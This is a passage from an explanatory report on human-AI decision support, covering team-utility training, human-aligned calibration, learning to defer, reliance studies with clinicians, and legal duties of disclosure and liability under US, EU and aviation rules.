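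| Clinician on routine cases, B on hard ones | 57 | 34 | 91 |

Model A is more accurate than model B, and it beats the clinician on both kinds of case. But it is good at much the same things as the clinician, so turning to it for hard cases adds only two correct decisions. Model B does badly on routine cases, where the clinician doesn't need it, but adds ten correct decisions on the hard ones.

The total of 91 is correct only if the clinician always knows which cases are hard. If the clinician recognises only a share $q$ of each kind of case, and these mistakes are independent of whether the clinician or the model would have been right, the expected total with model B is $72 + 19q$. If $q$ is below about 68%, the clinic would do better to buy model A and follow it every time. A buyer can find out which model would do better only by having clinicians and both models work through the same cases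 and counting the results separately for each kind.

### Training for the team's result

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put the joint result of the user and the model into the training objective. In their setting, the model recommends an answer and states its confidence, and the user either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth $-\beta$, and solving the case alone subtracts $\lambda$ for the user's effort.

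| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | $1$ | $-\beta$ |
| Solve the case alone | $1-\lambda$ | $-\beta-\lambda$ |

Suppose the user solves a share $a$ of cases correctly and believes the model's stated confidence $c$. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

$$c - (1-c)\beta \;\geq\; a - (1-a)\beta - \lambda, \quad\text{or}\quad c \geq a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

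For a user who is always right but finds the work burdensome ($a = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$), the threshold is 75%. If the penalty for a mistake is 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 92%.

Training then looks for the model $h$ that gives the highest expected utility for the pair:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; E[U(m, d)]$$

Here $m$ is the user's choice to accept or solve, and $d$ is the final decision. Below the threshold, the user ignores the advice, so the model's errors don't affect $d$. Training can give up accuracy on those cases to get more predictions that are both confident and correct.

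Bansal and colleagues compared this with ordinary log-loss training on six datasets, using two types of model. Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, usually with some loss of accuracy. For a linear model that predicted deaths in hospital, expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%.

However, the gain may not be real. Expected utility relies on the model's own probabilities, so it can rise just because the model becomes more confident about answers it already had right. Utility based on counts of right and wrong decisions rose in only 3 of the 12 comparisons, all of them on artificial data. For the hospital model, it fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Anyone who trains a model this way should count right and wrong decisions on held-out cases before preferring it to an ordinary one.

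On a credit-risk dataset, an ordinary model with 73% accuracy gave an expected utility of 0.487, less than the 0.5 the simulated user would have got by solving every case alone. Training for the team's utility instead produced a model that was never confident enough for the user to accept its advice, which had the same effect as not using a model at all.

These tests used a simulated user instead of people. The simulated user is equally accurate on every case, unlike the clinician in the example above, and trusts a confident model completely. Bansal and colleagues warn that such trust would be dangerous in practice, because a model that has been reliable can still fail when conditions change.

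### Information that the model lacks

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists ways in which people and models differ, including their goals, past experience and information. People can have information that a model lacks, as when a doctor sees how ill a patient looks or a judge talks to the defendant. Rastogi and colleagues point out that some experiments remove this advantage by giving participants only the information that the model has. Such experiments may understate what people can add.

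*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a perfectly calibrated probability can mislead a sensible user who knows something the model doesn't. In a made-up example, a model estimates the chance of a disease from a blood test. The doctor also knows which patients exercised hard the day before, which can harmlessly raise the result.

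| | Model's score is 40% | Model's score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor not worried | 18 of 60 have the disease (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Doctor worried | 22 of 40 (55%) | 52 of 60 (87%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The bottom row shows that the model is calibrated. The doctor's judgement is informative too, since 74% of the patients who worry the doctor have the disease, compared with 26% of the others. But among patients who don't worry the doctor, a higher score goes with a lower risk, because the doctor often knows of a harmless cause for the high result.

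Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 25%. Among the patients who don't worry the doctor, the doctor should treat those with a score of 40% but not those with a score of 60%. A sensible doctor becomes more willing to treat as the score rises, and so will make the wrong choice for at least one of these groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this can happen even if the model's score is the true probability given the facts it has.

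They propose a further requirement, human-alignment. Let $h$ be the user's own confidence that the outcome will occur, before seeing the advice, and let $b$ be the model's. The two are perfectly aligned if

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \leq P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad\text{whenever } h \leq h' \text{ and } b \leq b'$$

This means the outcome never becomes less likely when both the user and the model are at least as confident as before. The example breaks the rule by 10 percentage points, the gap between 30% and 20%. One remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The doctor would record an impression first, and the system would then show 30%, 20%, 55% or 87%. This adds a step for every patient and requires enough past cases in which doctors recorded their impressions.

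The evidence that alignment improves decisions is encouraging but comes from simple tasks. In existing data on four such tasks, people with advice outperformed the model only when naming the city in a photograph, the task with the best alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment with 703 people. Each person saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw the model's probability, and could then change the guess.

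The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. When a player's first guess was not the best one, the chance of ending with the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the better-aligned groups. But biasing the cards also changed what the players knew. In a cleaner comparison that kept the cards the same and recalibrated only the advice, the gain was about 2 points.

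Alignment may also help people learn when to trust a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best policy is one cut-off on the model's score for each level of the user's confidence. With three levels of confidence and 100 possible scores, the user has to learn three cut-offs, whereas without alignment there may be 300 combinations to learn separately. The proof assumes that the user finds out what happened after every decision, which many caseworkers and emergency doctors never do.

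### Learning to defer

In the clinic example, the clinician decided when to use the model. Learning to defer trains the system to make that choice. It fits a model $h$ together with a rule $r$ that hands some cases to a person, where $r(x) = 1$ means that the person decides. A common form of the objective is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-r(x_i))\,\text{loss}(h(x_i), y_i) + r(x_i)\big(\text{loss}(m_i, y_i) + c\big)\Big]$$

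where $m_i$ is the person's decision on case $i$ and $c$ is the cost of the person's time. The model's errors count only on the cases it keeps, so training can concentrate on those.

In selective prediction, an older method, the model abstains whenever its confidence is low, regardless of how well the person would do. Model A is right on 98% of routine cases and 65% of hard ones, so it would hand over the hard cases. The clinician gets only 60% of those right, so overall accuracy would fall from 85% to 83%. A rule trained to defer would compare the model's error rate with the clinician's. With no penalty for using the clinician's time, model A would keep every case under this rule, while model B would hand over the routine cases and keep the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 91%.

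A system that handles some cases without a person has automated them, which may be unacceptable in a hospital or a court. In decision support, the system can instead withhold its recommendation when the person is likely to do better without it. Bansal and colleagues note that users may still form their own view of when to rely on the remaining advice, so a developer may need to account for that in training. The method also needs past decisions by people like those who will use the system. If a clinic later hires less experienced staff, the system will leave them cases they are not ready for.

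### A wrong belief about how past patients were treated

A user can also reason sensibly from a prediction and still go wrong, if they are mistaken about the data the model was trained on. Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient will live for two months. A doctor who believes the patients in the training data had very little treatment might reasonably try something stronger. If the doctor believes they had the strongest treatment available, he or she might instead choose palliative care to spare the patient further suffering.

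In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically. Their user first treats the prediction as evidence about past patients and how well the treatment works, and updates their beliefs about both by the rules of probability. The user then chooses the action with the best expected result. The prediction model predicts outcomes under past care and does not take the treatment as an input.

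In their simplest case, a patient's outcome is on average

$$\text{outcome} = x + \text{effect} \times \text{dose}$$

where $x$ describes the patient's health and higher outcomes are better. The dose can be read as the difference from a standard dose. In truth, each extra unit improves the outcome by 1, and past patients received 1 unit more than the standard on average. A perfectly calibrated model therefore predicts $x + 1$, which is 2 for a patient with $x = 1$.

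The user has to choose between the standard dose and one extra unit, and will give the extra unit if its expected benefit is more than 0.5. Before seeing the prediction, the user expects a benefit of 1, gives the extra unit, and the patient's expected outcome is 2. But the user wrongly believes that past patients received 1 unit less than the standard. The prediction of 2 then fits only if

$$2 = 1 + \text{effect} \times (-1)$$

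so the user concludes that each extra unit does harm, with an effect of −1. The user gives the standard dose, and the expected outcome falls to 1. Every step of the reasoning was correct except the starting belief about past treatment.

If the developer discloses the true average dose, the equation becomes $2 = 1 + \text{effect} \times 1$. The user concludes that the effect is +1 and gives the extra unit. Better calibration could not have helped, because the same predictions would be perfectly calibrated if the treatment did harm and past patients had received less of it.

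The example assumes a user who is completely certain of the wrong belief. In simulations with less certain users, wrong beliefs about past treatment still led to worse outcomes in some settings. But a user who was wrong only about the treatment effect corrected that belief after seeing the prediction and chose better. The example and simulations all used artificial data and a perfectly rational user who saw a single prediction. Real doctors may draw much weaker conclusions from a score, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit.

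Disclosure takes little effort, though, and Nyberg and colleagues note that reporting guidelines already recommend that developers describe the treatments past patients received. They also suggest asking future users what they believe about the training data, simulating the decisions that would follow, and correcting any belief that leads to harm. For the ward alert, this could mean telling nurses that the score is based on patients who received the hospital's usual care, including calls to a doctor.

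### Combinations of people and models in experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They tested for augmentation, which means that the person and the model together do better than the person alone, and for synergy, which means that they do better together than either does alone. In the clinic example, using model A for hard cases gives augmentation without synergy (83 together, against 81 for the person alone and 85 for the model alone), and using model B gives both.

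The average experiment resembled model A. Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among set options, as most users of decision support do.

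The result depended heavily on whether people or the model did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the model by 0.54 when the model was better. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model 73% and the combination 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the model 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the model.

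Neither showing an explanation nor showing the model's confidence made a significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Synergy was −0.31 when people had explanations but no such feedback. It was 0.3 when they had both, although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. The studies differed in other ways too, so experiments that vary the explanation itself are a better guide to its effect.

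Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies for an update that covers generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with a model again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the model alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the model, by 0.35. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the work between person and model was associated with better results on both comparisons. The researchers call these two associations exploratory, and they did only small checks of the agents' work.

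A hospital can't tell from these averages alone whether it should take the person out of the decision. The experiments scored answers on measures the researchers chose, usually accuracy, and a model that scores higher against faulty labels may be worse for patients. Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is augmentation, meaning whether people decide better with the model than without it. But a hospital that reports only augmentation may miss that its staff are rejecting much of the model's correct advice.

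### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice in favour of one's own wrong judgement. Measuring either one directly requires recording the person's judgement before they see the advice. The share of advice that users accept is not enough, because a user who accepts 90% of it may still be following incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice.

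Some over-reliance is compatible with good judgement. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the doctor cannot tell which answers are wrong. The doctor does best by always following the model, but in 7% of all cases (0.7 × 0.1) this means giving up a correct answer for a wrong one, which counts as over-reliance. A rate of zero is therefore the wrong target unless users have some way to detect the model's errors.

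The highest measured rates come from mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 images with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings otherwise | Correct readings with a wrong suggestion |
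|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of 37 to 60 percentage points probably overstates over-reliance as defined here, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. A system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is also worse than most hospitals would accept. Even so, experience did not fully protect the radiologists.

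*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Wrong AI advice often lowered their performance. The evidence was mixed on whether experts benefit less from advice. Only two studies took place in real clinical settings.

### Trials of clinicians with language models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which under-reliance was a likelier problem than over-reliance. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access missed most of the possible gain. The scores don't measure how often physicians rejected correct suggestions,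 and some may have written poor prompts.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, used the same cases but changed how the physician and the model worked together. The trial gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and list where they agreed and disagreed. Physicians who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards, though a second look at the case may account for part of that rise. The model alone scored 87%.

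Among the physicians who answered first, the model's advice improved the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The physicians also influenced the model. In a sample of cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% when the model did. A developer who wants an independent second opinion should have the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

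*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI system that advises doctors during consultations. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the system and 74.6% with it. Doctors working without the system could not look anything up, though they could in a real clinic. One of the researchers works for the company that sells the system.

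When the system's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the advice and 38.8% where the doctor could not. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the advice, so the 55.8% figure alone would exaggerate how much doctors over-relied on it. The difference was not statistically significant.

Both 2026 trials used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have since surpassed. A better model will give wrong advice less often, but it will also outperform the physician more often. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the model outperforms the person, the two together do worse than the model alone.

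Results from simulated cases may not carry over to real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. It found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot and those whose patients had not, in diagnosis, tests, treatment or anything else it examined. Comparing notes cannot show whether the physicians weighed the chatbot's assessments and reached their own conclusions or paid the assessments little attention.

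## Establishing who answers for the decision and what they must be told

Suppose a patient on the ward dies an hour after the nurse dismissed an alert. The hospital will ask the nurse why, and a court may too. The nurse is the responsible decision-maker, the person who must justify the decision and may have to answer for the result. Whether the nurse can justify it depends on what the nurse knew about the alert, and so partly on what the law requires developers and hospitals to disclose.

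### Who decides and who can be held liable

| Decision-maker | Who has the final say | Who may be liable | What others must tell the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or nurse | The clinician | The clinician and hospital for negligence, the manufacturer for a defective product | In the US, the basis for the advice, unless the FDA regulates the software as a device. In the EU, the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, from 2027 or 2028 |
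| Pilot | The captain | The captain, the airline and the manufacturer | The limits and procedures in approved manuals. Rules specific to AI are still proposals |
| Air traffic controller | The controller, though a captain may depart from an instruction in an emergency | The controller, the managers and the air traffic service | As for pilots |
| Judge | The judge | In the US, nobody for damages in most cases, but the parties can appeal | In Wisconsin, written warnings about the limits of a risk score |
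| Child protection screener | The screener, sometimes with a supervisor | The agency, within the limits of immunity law | In the US, mostly what the agency's own policy provides |

A clinician is generally liable for negligence if their care fell below what a competent colleague would have given and this harmed the patient. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this rule to advice from a model and concludes that a US doctor who gives standard care is usually not liable, even if the model correctly recommended something else that would have helped the patient more. A doctor who departs from standard care and harms the patient risks liability, whether or not the model recommended the departure. The law therefore encourages doctors to use a model to confirm what they would have done anyway, and to ignore unusual advice even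 when it is right.

Developers themselves face more liability in Europe. A 2024 EU directive on defective products counts software as a product. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, an injured patient can claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The patient must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, although a court may presume this when the technology makes proof too difficult.

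Aviation law makes the captain the final authority over the aircraft, but that did not settle whether to obey a machine or a person when their instructions conflicted. In 2002 a controller in Zurich told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, and seconds later the aircraft's collision-avoidance system signalled them to climb. They followed the controller, while the crew of a cargo aircraft followed their own system's signal to descend. The two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even against a controller's instruction, and the controller is not responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart while they do so. On the night of the collision the controller was working alone, with the telephone lines down and part of the warning equipment out of use. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers of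 the air traffic company of negligent homicide.

US judges are immune from damages for their rulings, so they answer for a decision by giving reasons that a higher court can review. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Any report that gives a judge the score must include warnings, for example that the company keeps the weighting of the inputs secret and that the score is based on data about groups. The warnings encourage caution but don't help the judge work out whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

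In child protection, the person who decides may have little personal liability and little information. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores each report of possible neglect from 1 to 20. A call screener decides whether to investigate, but a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate a report with one of the highest scores. In the US, immunity rules often protect individual workers from lawsuits, and no federal law requires the agency to explain the score to the worker or the family.

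### The US test for clinical software

US law gives developers a strong incentive to show clinicians the basis for a recommendation. Under the 2016 statute mentioned earlier, software that shows this basis and meets three other criteria is not a medical device. The FDA (2026) explains in its guidance how it interprets all four criteria.

| Criterion | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Data.** The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Uses one potassium result from the patient's record | Analyses a heart tracing, or glucose readings taken every 30 minutes |
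| **Medical information.** It displays or analyses the kind of information that clinicians use in care | Matches a diagnosis to treatment guidelines | Analyses a file of the patient's genetic variants |
| **Recommendation.** It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
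| **Independent review.** It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it | Shows how the patient's details match each guideline | Ranks options without showing which facts affected the ranking |

Software that fails any criterion can still go on sale, but the FDA regulates it as a device. A developer of non-urgent software can therefore either give clinicians enough information to check the advice or submit to more oversight.

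The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians the information they need to review the software's recommendations independently. Developers should state what the software is for, including its intended users and patients, and list the inputs, how to obtain them and what quality is required. They should also explain in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can see whether the data represent their own patients. Each recommendation should come with relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record.

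In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure meets the criterion because it names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient fits them and flags missing data. Another tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. Its developer discloses its purpose, intended patients and summary performance. The FDA still treats the tool as a device because a doctor cannot see exactly which information it uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

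The FDA does not ask developers to reveal every calculation inside the model. The same requirement applies however complex or secret the software's workings are, and developers may use other methods that serve the purpose. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians and advises putting the information most relevant to the decision first.

However, the statutory criterion depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, so a tool can meet it even if its users click through every screen without reading. The FDA notes only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A hospital therefore can't assume from a product's legal status that its staff have the time or training to review the software's output.

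### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA treated software that gave a single answer as failing the recommendation criterion. Covington, a law firm, points out that this seemed to require developers to list several options even when only one was medically sensible. The FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute but no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a tool may recommend one approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

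The FDA is declining to enforce a rule that it still believes applies to such software, and it could start enforcing it without any change in the statute. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, therefore goes too far in saying that the software can now count as a non-device. Covington also notes that the FDA doesn't define when a single option is "clinically appropriate".

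In 2022 the FDA placed its limit on urgent decisions under the recommendation criterion, where critics said it had no basis in the statute. The limit now falls mainly under the independent review criterion, because a clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice. The change has not made it much weaker. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

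The ward alert falls on the device side of this line. The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of deterioration. No explanation on the nurse's screen, however good, would change that classification.

The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, which it believes gets worse under time pressure. Cooley objects that the FDA supports this with a single article from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The objection to the evidence is fair when applied to urgency. But the mammogram experiment described earlier found that wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, so the concern about automation bias in general doesn't depend on that one article. It also seems right that if the nurse cannot check the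 alert at the bedside, someone else should have checked it beforehand.

Covington also points out that the FDA does not define "time-critical" or explain how medical chatbots or other generative AI could meet the criteria. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a decision-support tool for patients remains a device.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Most duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, emergency triage or helping judges. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, regulated under laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices that need outside assessment.

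The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | Already applies |
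| Explain a system's purpose, accuracy and limits in instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Provider | The same dates |
| Assign overseers with competence, training and authority (Article 26) | Deployer | The same dates |
| Tell people that an Annex III system is helping to make decisions about them (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
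| Explain an individual decision to the person it affects (Article 86) | Deployer | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and ignore or reverse it. Where appropriate, the overseer must also be able to stop the system. These requirements apply to the system's design, so a provider that supplies a score without explaining its limits would be in breach regardless of what the nurse did with it.

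Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products. A patient ranked by an emergency triage system would have this right, but a patient affected by the ward alert probably would not.

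The date for Article 86 is less certain than the others. The 2026 regulation postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a plain reading it took effect on the general date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the provider's duty to supply instructions for use. A deployer could therefore owe somebody an explanation more than a year before the provider has to supply the information needed for it. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a careful deployer will require this information in its contract with the provider.

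The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged alert bought in early 2028 without these duties ever applying.

The European Union also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they now have to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter duty to assign a competent overseer to a high-risk system remains, but it too has been postponed.

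### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

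The GDPR's restrictions on decisions based "solely" on automated processing can cover decision support even when a person makes the final choice. In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had decided. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

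The ruling concerned credit, and courts haven't settled how far it applies to hospitals or child protection. Its reasoning fits the caseworker from the first section, who has four minutes per file and follows every score. If an office's records show that staff almost never depart from the score, its decisions may fall under Article 22 even with a caseworker involved. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

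In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand it.

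A useful reply to a rejected applicant might be that her application would have succeeded with one missed payment instead of three. She could then correct a wrong record or challenge the weight given to late payments. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

Both rulings protect the person affected by the decision, not the person who makes it, but in practice both people need much of the same information. A caseworker who doesn't know what drove a score can't explain it to a parent or judge whether it was right. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

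### Explanations for pilots and controllers

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that civil aviation is one of the sectors where the AI Act's requirements take effect mainly through the sector's own safety law. As a first step, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

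EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an AI application produces its results. It separates explanations for the people who use a system in operation from those for its designers and auditors. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, a controller needs to know why the system recommended a clearance in order to judge whether it is safe. A developer investigating a failure needs to know which internal factors produced it, but a controller with 20 seconds to separate two aircraft could not use that explanation. A regulator needs evidence in terms of established operating standards.

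EASA (2026) also asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions, and states that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Its approach to software tools resembles the FDA's in that developers must prove more in advance when users can check less. A tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

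The pilots' association ECA wants a stricter rule. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or trace how they reach an output. Excluding them would protect pilots from answering for advice they cannot examine, but it would also rule out systems whose reliability regulators could establish by testing. The collision-avoidance rule shows that a pilot can act responsibly on a command without reviewing the reasons for it. This works because the procedure is clear, pilots train for it, and the rules set in advance which instruction has priority.

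### How lay people judge doctors who use AI

Juries decide many malpractice cases in the US, so what ordinary people think of a doctor's use of AI affects the doctor's risk of liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

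When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose brought no similar benefit. This differs from the legal analysis by Price and colleagues, in which standard care is the safer choice. Participants seem to have given doctors credit both for giving standard care and for following the system.

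In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too. Some were also told how often the system made mistakes, and they were less likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with it.

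A radiologist who expects such verdicts has a reason to act on alerts that the patient would be better off without. In the threshold formula from earlier, a missed case that is nine times as bad as a false alert gives a threshold of 10%. Suppose being sued for ignoring a correct alert adds ten units to the radiologist's own cost of a miss, on the same scale. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9 + 10} = 5\%$$

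The radiologist now accepts 19 false alerts for each true one instead of 9, and the patients undergo the extra scans and biopsies. A hospital can reduce this pressure by keeping a record of the model's error rates, which staff could later show to a court.

In both experiments, people working alone judged short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of how many cases it would change.

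### The objection that oversight shifts blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at an especially difficult moment.

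*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and concludes that people are generally unable to perform the role the policies give them. They follow wrong advice, override correct advice and do not reliably notice errors. Worse, requiring oversight can make an agency feel entitled to use a tool it could not otherwise defend, and lets it blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

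The ward nurse fits this description well. The nurse did not choose the label, can't see the training data, has eleven other patients, and may have to explain every dismissed alert to a manager. Disclosure can make the nurse's position worse if the hospital can cite a page of warnings that nobody had time to read as evidence that it informed the staff.

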